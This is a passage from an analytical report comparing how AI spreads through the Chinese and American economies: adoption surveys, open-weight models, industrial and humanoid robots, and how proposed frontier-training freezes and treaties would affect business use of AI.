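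China's growth in Microsoft's data is even harder to believe than its level. The Chinese share rose by 0.1 percentage points in the first quarter of 2026, the smallest rise of any economy in the table. China Innovation Watch reports that 602 million Chinese people used generative AI in December 2025, up 141.7 percent in a year. BOFIT (2026), an institute of the Bank of Finland, likewise found in August that user numbers for Chinese models had risen sharply. Microsoft has probably missed much of the growth, although adoption could have stalled just after it more than doubled.

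| Source and date | Whom it covers | What counts as use | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAS, July 2024 | Organisations | Any use of generative AI | 83% | 65% |
| McKinsey, March 2025 | Respondents in Greater China and North America | Regular use at work | 56% | 57% |
| China Innovation Watch, December 2025 | The general public | Any use of generative AI | 42.8% | 54.6% |
| Microsoft, early 2026 | People aged 15 to 64, estimated mainly from Windows data | Any use in the quarter | 16.4% | 31.3% |

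The comparison from China Innovation Watch also favours the United States, where it puts the share of people using AI at 54.6 percent, against 42.8 percent in China, but perhaps only because the two figures cover different age groups. The Chinese figure is 602 million users divided by the whole population, including small children and the very old, while the American figure appears to come from a survey of adults aged 18 to 64. China has about 977 million people aged 15 to 64, so if all the users were in that group, the Chinese share would be 62 percent. Some users are certainly younger or older, so the actual share for that group is lower. The two countries may well be about level in the share of people who use AI at all.

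USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* (2026) reports from a June 2025 Census Bureau survey that 57 percent of Americans had used AI tools. But respondents answered for their households, so the figure could include people who had never used AI themselves but lived with someone who had. Only 20.9 percent reported using AI as an assistant for work.

The Census Bureau's survey of firms put AI use at about 10 percent in the autumn of 2025, when it asked about AI in producing goods or services. A few months later it asked about AI in any business function, and the figure rose to 17 or 18 percent, mostly because of the new question. Both figures are far below the 65 percent that SAS found, mainly because most American firms are very small and SAS surveyed larger organisations. A Chinese survey of small firms on the same terms would be more useful than any of the comparisons above, but there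 doesn't seem to be one.

None of these surveys measures intensity of use well, although intensity matters most in Ding's theory. SAS's question about full implementation comes closest. It shows a slight lead for the United States, but it dates from the summer of 2024, before either country had useful agents.

### Open-weight models as a means of diffusion

Chinese companies make many of their best models open-weight, which most leading American companies don't do. A firm can train such a model further on its own documents and run it on its own computers, without paying the developer or sending the developer confidential records. A firm without suitable computers can rent them from a cloud company, and because several cloud companies can offer the same model, competition keeps the price down.

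Chinese models are also cheap for customers who don't want to run them themselves. *U.S.-China Competition for Artificial Intelligence Markets*, a study by Wang and Siler-Evans (2026) for the research organisation RAND, puts the price of Chinese models at a sixth to a quarter of that of American rivals. China Innovation Watch found a larger gap on business workloads, where DeepSeek V3.2 cost about a twenty-fifth as much to run as GPT-5.4. Price matters less to individuals, because nearly every company offers a free version.

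By some measures the strategy has worked very well. Chan testified that Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and that developers have built more new models on Chinese models than on American ones. BOFIT counts four Chinese models among the five best open-weight models and cites reports that the German engineering company Siemens has been experimenting with Chinese models.

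By other measures China is still far behind. Wang and Siler-Evans found that American models received about 93 percent of visits to chatbot websites worldwide in August 2025. Chinese models had jumped from 3 to 13 percent of visits in the two months after DeepSeek released its R1 model that January, but they evidently lost part of this gain by August. As The Wire China points out, the real reach of Chinese open models is difficult to measure from downloads or visits. An automated system can download the same model thousands of times, while a bank that runs a model on its own servers may download it once and never return to the developer's website.

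Open-weight models also spread AI in the United States. Airbnb's customer service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen, which Airbnb's chief executive called fast, capable and inexpensive. Chan says a growing number of Silicon Valley startups also build on Chinese open models. He notes that CAISI and others have found Chinese models weaker than American ones in basic safety features, such as resistance to prompts meant to bypass their restrictions. He suggests the US government might offer American laboratories financial or other incentives to develop their own open models.

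Chan counts the shortage of strong American open models as a gap in the country's AI industry. But in Ding's terms, American firms' use of Chinese models is closer to a strength, because diffusion capacity includes adopting foreign technology well. An American company that uses a cheap Chinese model is doing what American manufacturers did with European inventions. CSIS instead concludes that some of the diffusion credited to the United States in adoption comparisons depends on Chinese models. That dependence is a good reason to worry about losing the supply, but it doesn't make American firms worse at adopting AI.

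China could also stop supplying new models. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) found that leaders of Chinese laboratories reported no government pressure to close their models, despite press reports suggesting that Beijing was considering limits on exporting the most advanced ones.

It isn't clear which country gains more from open-weight models at home. They should help small Chinese firms that can't afford American prices. But firms also need staff who can adapt the model and records in a form it can read, and American firms more often have both. Releasing a model's weights also leaves most of the work of turning it into a product to others. Scott Singer told DW that much of the race will depend on this "productization", meaning how much developers can build on a model and how much consumers like using the result.

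### Obstacles in China

Ding's simplest explanation for China's diffusion deficit is that its firms have less money to spend than firms in richer countries. A company in an inland province, for example, may not be able to afford expensive software. Low wages add to the problem by making it less worthwhile to save labour. Suppose a subscription costs $2,000 a year and saves an office 200 hours of work. It is worth buying if labour costs $30 an hour, because it saves $6,000, but not if labour costs $6 an hour, because it then saves only $1,200.

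This is also the best reason to think AI might spread better in China than earlier software did. If a Chinese developer offers the same service for $400, both offices should buy it. A staff member can also start using a chatbot on her phone, without the computers and industrial software that her firm never bought. China has skipped a stage before with mobile payments, which Ding notes spread quickly there partly because few people had credit cards.

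But mobile payments were a consumer product, and a shopkeeper could accept them by printing out a code, without reorganising his shop. A cheap model doesn't remove the obstacles to reorganising a business. A wholesaler that keeps its stock records in a notebook, for example, can't use even a free model to manage its stock. China's record with consumer apps is therefore good evidence about how well chatbots will spread there, but only weak evidence about AI in accounting departments.

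Chinese firms also face fierce competition, which Ding thinks is generally good for diffusion. In some industries, though, government support has attracted so many competitors that few firms make much profit. CSIS reports that total profits in the electric vehicle industry fell by 33 percent between 2017 and 2024. These firms have a strong motive to cut costs but less money to invest in ways to do it. A shortage of advanced chips also makes it harder for Chinese AI suppliers to serve them all.

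State direction can help when the government is willing to pay. Ding gives high-speed rail as an example of diffusion that Beijing could order even where it made little commercial sense. Officials can order a hospital to install a model in the same way, but they can't make doctors find it useful. Singer argues in *How China's AI diffusion plan could backfire* that AI Plus could produce huge growth but also hasten social unrest. If the government is worried about unemployed graduates, it might slow the programme just as firms begin to save a lot of labour.

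### Obstacles in the United States

The United States has money, cloud computing and the best models, yet it ranks only 21st in Microsoft's table. The United Arab Emirates is first with 70.1 percent, and France and Spain are both above 44 percent. Misra and colleagues find that AI use correlates strongly with income per person across countries, but that the United States uses AI less than its income would suggest. Microsoft's estimates for European countries are rougher because many Europeans refuse to share data with the company, but even a large error would not put the United States near the top.

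Public distrust is one possible reason. USAFacts reports that 14 percent of Americans trust the information they get from AI. In a 2024 Ipsos poll, 39 percent of Americans thought that products and services using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 83 percent of Chinese respondents. The Chinese sample, however, was more urban and educated than the country as a whole.

Far more Americans use AI than trust it, but distrust may affect how they use it. An American employee who expects errors will check everything, so AI saves her little time. If the errors are real, she is right to check, and a Chinese employee who trusts the same model may only be making more mistakes. Greater trust would therefore help China mainly on tasks that AI already does reliably.

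American adoption is also uneven. In the Census Bureau's household survey, reported use rose with income, from 40.2 percent in households with incomes under $25,000 to 76.7 percent in those with $150,000 or more. Microsoft's *United States AI adoption shows steady growth, but distribution remains uneven* finds large differences between states and counties. Firms in information technology, finance and professional services use AI much more than those in construction, hotels and restaurants. In Ding's theory, such uneven adoption would limit the gains from AI.

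Some of this unevenness is to be expected early on. Language models are more useful to a lawyer than to a roofer, so low use among roofers needn't be a failure of diffusion. Low use is more worrying in organisations with a lot of paperwork, such as small medical practices and local governments. They often have old software, no technical staff and good reasons to be careful with people's records. China has many such organisations too.

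### Which country leads in which sectors

The United States is probably ahead in office work and professional services. Its firms have more of the software and cloud services that AI needs, can pay for the best models, and have more reason to save time because wages are higher. The surveys support this only weakly, since McKinsey found the two regions level and SAS found more Chinese organisations using AI. But more American organisations said they had fully implemented it, and full implementation is a better guide than use to whether work has changed.

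The American lead is clearest in software. Most of the best coding agents are American, and American developers could use them as soon as they came out. China restricts access to foreign AI services, and the companies that make the best agents don't sell them there. China's industry ministry still treats the spread of coding tools to major software companies as a goal for 2028. The gap may not last long, because programmers adopt new tools quickly and Chinese coding models are improving.

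China is at least level with the United States in consumer services and may be ahead. Shen, in *China leads US in everyday AI apps but firms are overvalued*, reports that technology executives and investors give China the edge in getting AI applications to everyday users. Investors in Chinese apps aren't neutral, but China also did well in this area before AI. Its large companies already run apps for shopping, payments and deliveries, and they can add an assistant for hundreds of millions of people at once. The effect on productivity is less clear, because an assistant that helps someone order dinner saves a minute or two, and most of that time never appears in economic statistics.

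Government is the hardest sector to judge. Chinese officials are under more pressure from above to adopt AI. In February 2025, weeks after DeepSeek released its R1 model, Shenzhen's Futian district announced 70 "digital employees" built on DeepSeek's models. American federal agencies listed more than 1,700 uses of AI in their 2024 inventory, more than twice as many as the year before. Neither number measures how much work AI does. Chinese offices probably install AI faster, but an official who installs it to satisfy a superior may not use it much.

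Premise 3, then, is probably false today for most of the service economy. The weaker claim that China is becoming better at diffusion than the United States is plausible, because cheap models remove one of the main obstacles Ding identified. But the evidence so far shows that Chinese people and firms are quickly adopting AI, not yet that they use it more intensively than Americans do. Anyone defending the premise today has to rely mainly on its last clause, that China's advantage is greatest in industry.

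## China's factories and robots as a source of AI advantage

China's factories are the strongest support for premise 3. Manufacturing makes up about a quarter of the Chinese economy but only about a tenth of the American one, and China installs more industrial robots each year than all other countries combined. According to Brookings, the United States leads in software and agents, but China leads in physical AI, also called embodied AI, which acts through robots, vehicles and other machines. If AI's largest gains come from running machines, China could benefit more from AI than the United States even if its offices lag behind American ones in using it. But many robots contain little or no AI, and a country can build and install many robots without becoming especially productive.

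### How many robots each country uses

The standard robot counts come from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), a trade association, and cover industrial robots, which are mostly programmable arms that weld, lift or assemble. According to IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, factories worldwide installed about 600,000 of them in 2025, and China's share of installations rose to 59 percent. Its share had been 54 percent in 2024. The number of robots in use in China first exceeded two million that year, according to IFR figures in China Daily (2025).

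| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial robots in use, 2024 | 2,027,000 | 393,700 |
| Industrial robots installed, 2025 | 354,000 | almost 38,500 |
| Share of world installations, 2025 | 59% | about 6% |
| Robots in use per 10,000 manufacturing workers | 166 | 307 |

In the last row of the table, however, the United States is ahead, with nearly twice as many robots per manufacturing worker as China, though IFR ranks it only eighth in the world, far behind South Korea with 1,220. People still quote an older IFR figure for China, 470 in 2023, which put it ahead of Germany and Japan. The new figure is lower because it is based on many more workers. The old one implies that China had fewer than 40 million manufacturing workers, while the new one implies about 122 million, which is much closer to the actual number.

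In Ding's theory, how intensively a country uses a technology matters more than how early it starts, and robots per worker is a measure of that intensity. By this measure, even China's yearly installations look less extraordinary. In 2025 China installed about 29 robots for every 10,000 manufacturing workers, and the United States about 30. China is probably still catching up in robots per worker, because its robots are newer and fewer of its purchases replace worn-out machines. For some purposes, such as winning export markets or producing weapons in a long war, the total number of robots matters more than the number per worker, and China's total is about five times America's.

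Chinese companies made 55 percent of the robots installed in China in 2025, down from 57 percent in 2024. Their sales grew 15 percent, while foreign suppliers' sales grew 27 percent, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026). The electronics, car, and metal and machinery industries took about 72 percent of the robots. So Chinese automation is concentrated in a few industries that export a lot, and is much less common in the rest of manufacturing.

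### Robots without AI

Most of these machines use little modern AI. *Embodied AI* (Chang, Arcesati and Junusova, 2026), a study for the German research institute MERICS, describes the typical robot in a Chinese factory as a fixed machine that does one job. A welding robot on a car assembly line follows a path that an engineer programmed, even if the car body isn't there. The IFR counts it the same as a robot that uses a camera and a trained model to pick mixed parts out of a bin, so the figures measure automation more than the diffusion of AI.

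AI could extend automation to factories that have had little use for robots. Suppose an engineer charges $5,000 to program and test a robot for a new part. A factory that makes 100,000 of them pays five cents each, but a workshop that makes 500 pays $10 each and will probably keep doing the job by hand. If AI cuts the cost of programming to $200, the workshop pays 40 cents each. The IFR expects easier programming and better machine vision to bring in new kinds of customers. China has many small workshops, as well as many technicians who already know how to install and maintain robots, the sort of skill Ding's theory emphasises.

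The Chinese government is counting on something like this. IFR's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026) reports that the five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 steers AI research towards physical applications, with robots as a main source of growth. AI Plus also treats robots as one way to spread AI. But both policies only state what the government intends, and the robots that Chinese factories have already installed are mostly evidence about an earlier technology.

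### Two loops

*Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) makes the more ambitious argument that factories will give China better AI as well as more places to use it. Luong wrote it for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. In the first loop, which is digital, Chinese laboratories release open-weight models, other developers adapt them and publish their versions, and the laboratories learn from the results. The second loop runs through the physical economy, and cheap open models connect the two.

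In the second loop, a factory that makes phone casings, for example, might download a small open model that can interpret images and use it to catch scratched casings. Engineers train the model further on a few thousand photographs from the factory's production line and run it on a modest computer nearby. Every day the factory's cameras record more casings, including some with scratches that the model missed, and the engineers use these pictures to train a better version. The factory can then use the model for harder inspections, which produce more data.

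None of this requires the most advanced chips. Luong cites researchers at the American chip company Nvidia, who estimate that small models cost a tenth to a thirtieth as much as frontier models and think these models can do most of the routine work in AI agents. American export controls restrict the chips needed to train frontier models, so Luong thinks the controls slow the digital loop but barely affect the physical one.

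Luong documents the digital loop well. Developers had made more than 100,000 models from Alibaba's Qwen family by the end of 2025, and the number of Chinese open models grew from 32 to 337 in three years. Luong gives much less evidence for the physical loop. The main example is a factory in Guangdong where AI inspection with high-definition cameras cut equipment repair rates by 20 percent and saves about $140,000 a year. For the loop to give China an advantage in AI, the factory's data would also have to improve models that other firms use. The example doesn't show this, and Luong mostly writes about how it could happen.

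Factory use may not improve the models automatically. Their openness makes them cheap, but it also cuts their developers off from the data. When a factory runs a downloaded Alibaba model on its own computer, Alibaba never sees the inspection photographs, whereas the provider of a closed model may at least see how customers use it. Photographs of scratched phone casings also do little to help a firm that inspects welds.

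Luong concedes that Chinese data are a problem. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, wrote in 2025 that the country's high-quality data were fragmented, and called this a leading obstacle to better models. The government has tried to help by letting companies record data as an asset in their accounts. That gives companies a reason to collect data, but may also discourage them from sharing them with competitors.

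The loop is more plausible for robots than for inspection cameras. Developers of language models could start with the text of the internet, but there is no comparable store of recorded movements, so a country that puts more robots to work may collect data that others can't download. But Chinese robot makers such as AgiBot and Fourier have published training data for others to use. If the loop works, diffusion would raise innovation capacity, and China's industrial lead could eventually become a lead in some kinds of AI. CSIS similarly suggests that earlier productivity gains could help pay for better models and infrastructure.

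### What Chinese AI companies build

In August 2026 RAND published *AI Development in the United States and China*, a broad comparison of AI developers in the two countries. RAND wanted to avoid judging either country by a few famous companies and government plans. Zhou (2026), in *US Think Tank Surveyed 1,181 Chinese and US Firms*, reproduces the report's opening in English, and *美智库* (2026), on the Chinese business site Huxiu, gives a fuller account.

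RAND gathered 26,629 candidates from career profiles, scientific papers, patents and lists of AI companies. It kept only commercial firms that develop their own AI, which left 743 American and 438 Chinese firms. Language models then searched for information about each firm and sorted it into categories. People checked a random sample of 25 firms without seeing the models' answers, and RAND dropped the categories where the two sets of answers often differed.

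Firms in the two countries use similar technology. About 19 percent of firms in each country build foundation models, the general models that others adapt, and the share using reinforcement learning is also the same in both. The firms differ in what they make and who they make it for. The approximate numbers of firms in the table are derived from RAND's percentages.

| What the firms work on | China | United States |
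|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | 30% (131 firms) | 15% (111) |
| Transport | 26% (114) | 15% (111) |
| Energy | 12% (53) | 6% (45) |
| Humanoid robots | 12% (53) | 2% (15) |
| Health care and life sciences | 17% (74) | 28% (208) |
| Software only | 26% (114) | 61% (453) |

China has slightly more firms developing AI in manufacturing, transport and energy than the United States, and far more in humanoid robots, while the United States has almost three times as many in health care. China's lead in the physical economy therefore seems more modest than the large one Chinese and Western commentators have inferred from the percentages. American developers are less concentrated in industry mainly because the United States has so many in other sectors.

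The true Chinese numbers are probably higher. RAND relied mostly on English-language sources, and a lot of Chinese AI work happens inside state companies, banks and grid operators that don't advertise it. A count of firms also gives a start-up with ten employees the same weight as the carmaker BYD.

A more basic limitation of the study as evidence for premise 3 is that it covers companies that develop AI, not those that only use it, so it describes the supply of industrial AI rather than its diffusion. But one finding does bear on diffusion, which is that about 57 percent of the Chinese developers belong to a larger group with other businesses, compared with 29 percent of the American ones. Huxiu's *美国兰德智库扒完1181家中美AI公司，发现真正的中美AI差异* (2026) gives the AI teams of carmakers, appliance companies and the national electricity grid as examples. A team inside a carmaker can walk over to the assembly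 line to see why its model failed, and it doesn't have to win the carmaker as a customer first. Such close contact between developers and users should help AI spread, at least within the group.

In a working paper of April 2026, summarised in HBS AI Institute's *The AI Race Goes Global*, the political scientists Hao Chen and Meg Rithmire call the Chinese state's strategy for encouraging industrial AI "diffusion-forward". In their account, the government treats AI as an input into production, like electricity or steel, and expects it to strengthen what China already does well. More than 2,000 government funds buy stakes in favoured industries, and local governments quickly turn central targets into projects of their own.

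The main case is UBTech, a robot company from Shenzhen. The city of Liuzhou, which has a large car industry, invested 200 million yuan (about $28 million) to bring UBTech's robots into its local supply chains. UBTech's plant there reportedly made its first Walker S2, a humanoid for factories, in June 2025 and its thousandth that December. This impressive pace shows how fast China can produce a robot once officials want one, but not whether the factories that received the robots produced more. UBTech has spent an average of 62 percent of its revenue on research and development, which suggests it still depends on investors as well as customers.

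### Humanoid robots

Humanoid robots are the most visible part of China's push into embodied AI. They depend more on AI than industrial arms do, because a robot that moves among people and unfamiliar objects can't rely on repeating a fixed path. Their appeal is that factories, shops and homes already suit the human body, so a good enough humanoid could work in all of them without changes to the buildings. That would avoid the kind of slow reorganisation that delayed the benefits of electricity.

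China clearly makes most of the world's humanoid robots, but nobody knows exactly how many there are. For the first half of 2026, ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) reports that two research firms estimated worldwide shipments at 19,100 and 22,000, while a Chinese industry alliance claimed that Chinese makers alone shipped more than 30,000. *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) reports another Chinese industry body's claim of more than 40,000, which is over twice the lowest worldwide estimate.

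The market research firm IDC counted nearly 25,000 humanoids in the same six months, but even reports that use its data give different shares for China. TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026) gives 77.9 percent, and Koetsier's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (2026) gives 95 percent. The most likely explanation is that the first figure is the share that went to customers in China and the second is the share that Chinese companies made.

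Few of the humanoid robots do factory work. 杨 (2026), in *Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%*, reports the research firm Counterpoint's breakdown by use of the 22,000 it counted. More than 60 percent went to entertainment, research, education and the collection of training data, 19 percent to guiding visitors and shop work, 13 percent to manufacturing and 5 percent to logistics. Manufacturing therefore received roughly 2,900 humanoid robots in half a year. Chinese factories installed about that many ordinary industrial robots every three days in 2025.

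Sales have kept growing since then. Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026) reports that companies shipped more than 16,000 humanoids worldwide in the third quarter, with most of the growth from parks, shops and other public places. The robots that collect training data are somewhat weaker evidence of demand, because the industry is partly its own customer. Local governments support centres where staff guide humanoids through tasks so that developers can record the movements. These centres may be a sensible investment, but Luong's physical loop relies on data from ordinary work, which they don't provide.

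In factories, humanoids mostly carry boxes, sort materials and do simple inspections. Chang and colleagues quote UBTech's founder as saying humanoids in Chinese factories are only half as efficient as people. The robots have trouble with jobs that take several steps or need fine control, such as plugging in cables and inserting small parts. In many of the videos of humanoids dancing or kickboxing, people programmed the movements in advance or controlled the robots remotely. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington think tank, found that neither China nor the West had the fully autonomous systems that some people expect to lead to AGI.

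Tao and Zhang report in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, that the sector has moved beyond small trials into routine use. 廖 (2026), writing for another state outlet in *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*, gives the same shipment figure but describes the factory lines as trials. Both accounts can be partly right, since sorting phones on a conveyor belt may already be routine in a few plants while most buyers are still finding out what the robots are good for.

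Cost is a further obstacle. Chang and colleagues put the average price of an industrial humanoid in China at 300,000 to 500,000 yuan. The brokerage Guotai Securities calculates that the price has to fall to 160,000 yuan, because a worker costs about 80,000 yuan a year and factory owners want their money back in two years. This assumes the robot does as much work as the worker. A robot that is half as efficient saves only 40,000 yuan a year on one shift, so the factory should pay no more than 80,000. If it can work two shifts, the limit returns to 160,000, minus the cost of electricity, repairs and someone to step in when it gets stuck.

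Robot prices and abilities are changing fast, and China has reached low prices sooner than its competitors. Unitree, the Hangzhou company that makes many of the robots in university laboratories, sells a small humanoid for $13,500. ITIF's *The U.S. Humanoid Robot Industry Is Falling Behind* (2026) quotes an earlier ITIF finding that many Chinese robots are 80 percent as good as the best foreign ones and much cheaper. A humanoid that became twice as efficient and half as expensive would pass Guotai's test in many factories. China would then be very well placed to make and use such robots, but it is too early to count those gains.

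### Parts, chips and robot software

Chinese robot makers depend on foreign suppliers for joint parts and computing. Chang and colleagues report that one German and two Japanese companies supply 90 percent of the special screws that turn a motor's rotation into precise straight movement. Swiss and Japanese companies still dominate the market for the best industrial robots. Chinese humanoid makers rely heavily on Nvidia's chips and its software for training and simulation.

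American researchers also led the development of robot models. Many of the newest robots use a vision-language-action model, which takes in camera images and an instruction such as "put the cup on the shelf" and produces movements. Google DeepMind developed the first one, and Google, Nvidia, Stanford and the start-up Figure AI are prominent in the field. Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, a study for the research firm Rhodium Group, find a similar division across the whole industry. They judge China dominant in connected devices, and the G7 countries and their partners dominant in semiconductors, cloud computing and digital applications.

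How much this matters depends on whether the supply continues. Buying Japanese screws and American chips is no more a failure of diffusion than American firms' use of Chinese models, but it becomes a weakness if the suppliers' governments stop the trade. Chinese laboratories have also made progress on robot models of their own. One in Shanghai built a robot-control model from a Qwen language model with only three billion parameters, tiny by frontier standards, so a shortage of the best chips may hamper this work less than it hampers frontier training. (Whether a freeze would cover such models depends on where it sets the limit.)

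The dependence is mutual. APCO, a consultancy, notes that Nvidia based its open design for humanoid robots on a Unitree machine. It also reports that the US government has moved to bar imports of new Chinese humanoid and four-legged robots on security grounds. The ban will make robots more expensive for American firms, which in Ding's terms lowers American diffusion capacity, though there may be good reasons to keep a rival country's machines, with their cameras and microphones, out of American buildings. From 29 December 2026, China will require export licences for large legged robots and their joints and software, according to Modern Robotics' *China's humanoid robot makers explained* (2026).

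### Diffusion or a new leading sector

China makes nine-tenths of the world's humanoid robots, but making robots is different from using them. Dominance of a new, fast-growing industry is what leading-sector theorists look for, and Japan's electronics industry held a similar position in the 1980s. Japan even had more than half of the world's industrial robots around 1990, shortly before its productivity growth almost stopped. Under Ding's theory, then, robot production doesn't prove that China is good at diffusion.

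The industry's finances don't fit leading-sector theory well either, since monopoly profits are unlikely when well over a hundred Chinese humanoid makers are competing on price. Modern Robotics reports that investment in the sector fell from 35.4 billion yuan in June 2026 to 8.7 billion in October, and that one analytics firm expects at least 15 percent of the makers to fail or be bought within three years. Chen and Rithmire worry that AI will worsen China's familiar pattern of too much capacity, weak demand at home and pressure to export.

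Price wars are bad for the companies that make robots but good for those that buy them. If a hundred makers lose money selling cheap machines to bakeries and furniture workshops, diffusion has succeeded even though the leading sector has failed. The same could be true of the many electric vehicle companies that drove down the cost of the batteries and sensors that robot makers now use. But price wars help diffusion only up to a point, because when falling prices spread to the customers' own industries, the customers have less money for robots.

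The best historical comparison for a defender of premise 3 is with American machine tools, not Japanese electronics. Robots could spread from electronics and cars to food, textiles, warehouses and hospitals, much as machine tools spread from trade to trade. The 28 percent of Chinese industrial robots that go outside the three largest groups of industries would then matter more than the record sales to carmakers. Such spread isn't unique to China, since American food companies installed about 30 percent more robots in 2025 than the year before.

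China's productivity record so far gives the comparison little support. World Bank economists estimated in 2020 that China's total factor productivity growth had fallen from nearly 3 percent a year in the decade before the 2008 financial crisis to less than 1 percent in the decade after it. China became the world's largest market for industrial robots during that second decade. Wasteful investment in property and infrastructure contributed to the slowdown, and growth might have been even slower without robots. Most of the period also predates modern AI. But robots had little visible effect on the wider economy in China's first five years or so as their largest buyer, so installing many of them doesn't automatically give a country an advantage.

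Part of the reason is the size of the sectors. Services make up about 80 percent of the American economy and a little under 60 percent of China's. Suppose AI adds one percentage point a year to productivity growth in American services, and half a point in American manufacturing and Chinese services. Overall American productivity growth would then rise by about 0.85 points. Chinese services would add a little under 0.3 points to China's overall growth, so AI would have to raise productivity growth in Chinese manufacturing by more than two points a year for China to keep up. That might be possible if robots become much more capable, but no country's factories have yet reported gains on that scale from AI. Unless Chinese factories achieve them, or service businesses adopt robots in large numbers, China's lead in industry will not make up for weaker performance in the rest of its economy.

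## What a frontier freeze would stop and what it would leave running

China's lead in factories and robots could outlast a frontier freeze only if the freeze let factories keep adopting AI. Under Premise 4, it would, because a freeze stops the training of more capable models but not the diffusion of existing ones. Whether that is right depends on the freeze's terms. Since 2025, researchers, politicians and AI company employees have proposed limits on training, research, releases and hardware, which would affect factories in very different ways.

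The United States and China have not agreed to any of them. In 2026, more than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed a letter that asked the US government to support international efforts to "pace" AI development but did not specify how. That September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent dismissed the idea of a pause on the grounds that "the Chinese won't pause", according to the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026).

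### Limits on training

The most detailed proposal is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would limit the computation used to train a model. The draft bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ (a one followed by 24 zeros) floating-point operations, the individual calculations a chip performs. The limit is 10²³ for further training of a model that already exists, and any run above 10²² needs approval.

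These limits are far below the current frontier. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, which the American company xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, or 500 times the limit. Even DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model known for being cheap to train, took about three times the limit. So neither country could train another model on the scale of its best ones, but both could keep running the models they have. Scher and colleagues want people to keep the benefits of existing services such as ChatGPT, and accept that nobody can stop the use of open-weight models that are already public.

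A freeze would also not affect most fine-tuning, in which a firm trains an existing model a little further on its own data. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, or word fragment, of text. A law firm that fine-tunes a model with 30 billion parameters on 100 million tokens of its contracts therefore uses about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ operations, less than a five-hundredth of the level at which it would have to report the run.

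Enforcement could be more disruptive than the limits themselves. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a facility open to inspectors. A manufacturer with a larger cluster might have to move it to a monitored data centre and use it remotely, as many firms already do when they rent from cloud companies. But if inspectors could not tell what some chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off, even if they were being used only to answer customers' questions.

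A different approach is to limit capability. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reports on legislation from Senator Bernie Sanders that would permanently ban superintelligence and create a federal department to police the industry. A ban that applied only to superintelligence would not affect business use, fine-tuning or robot training, but it would also allow a good deal of frontier training, since developers could keep improving their models until they came close to the limit. They might have trouble knowing when they were close. Scher and colleagues say they would prefer to limit capability, but chose to limit computation because nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it.

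The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* proposes a deal between the United States and China, called Plan A, that would delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Companies could keep using and selling existing systems, while monitors would check that data centres weren't secretly training more capable ones, according to Buteau's *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*.

Two other parts of Plan A matter more for national advantage. The first would require developers to publish their research. According to the summary in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, companies in several countries could reach comparable levels of capability, so Plan A would deliberately close much of the American lead. The second would limit how fast countries can deploy new computing power and robots, which would directly slow the kind of diffusion at which China is strongest.

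### Limits on research, releases and hardware

A ban on all AI research would stop far more than frontier model development. An engineer who works out how to make a model recognise bad welds is doing AI research, and so is anyone who develops a better way to train a robot's hand. Firms could still use finished products, but each new application would raise the question of whether adapting the product counted as research.

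Scher and colleagues propose a narrower draft treaty. It restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as research on better AI chips, but permits work on particular applications, including industrial automation. They dislike restricting research at all but think a limit on computation would fail without it, because algorithms keep improving. If the computation needed for the same performance keeps falling by about two-thirds a year, a model that takes 10²⁵ operations to train today will take less than 10²⁴ in a little over two years, and the treaty would allow it.

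*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), by members of the AI Futures Project, suggests restricting how AI companies use their own models. A company could use a model for AI research only after some time, perhaps nine months, had passed since it finished training the model. Outside customers could use the newest model immediately. This would slow the loop in which AI speeds up AI research and leave diffusion almost untouched, so it is closer to what premise 4 assumes than most of the stricter proposals are. But it wouldn't be a freeze, since people and older models could still build better models.

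The United States has already tried limiting releases. The Center for American Progress reports that the government used export controls to take Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models off the market for weeks, and that OpenAI agreed to a controlled release of GPT-5.6. Chinese open-weight models were exempt from the government's unpublished framework. Under such limits, firms can keep using and fine-tuning the models already available, but they can't use better models held inside laboratories.

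mtslive, in *America First*, sees an opportunity in this. American companies could release new models more slowly, to hold back the Chinese developers who depend on distilling them, and go on improving their models internally. mtslive admits that the effect on China is speculation, and that Chinese laboratories have also invented techniques that American ones now use.

Even if mtslive is right about China's dependence, a limit on American releases would leave the United States with a lead in the laboratory that didn't benefit American insurers and hospitals. If mtslive is wrong, Chinese open-weight models would eventually become the best ones available to businesses in either country.

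Limits on hardware would slow diffusion the most, because running a model for millions of people takes a lot of chips. Scher and colleagues consider banning the production of new AI chips, which would make cheating harder, but prefer to monitor production because of the value that new chips could create. They note that AI chips typically last only a few years. Under a complete ban, countries would have fewer working chips each year, and AI use would eventually have to shrink unless models needed less computing power. A ban on new data centres would be milder, since companies could still replace old chips in existing buildings.

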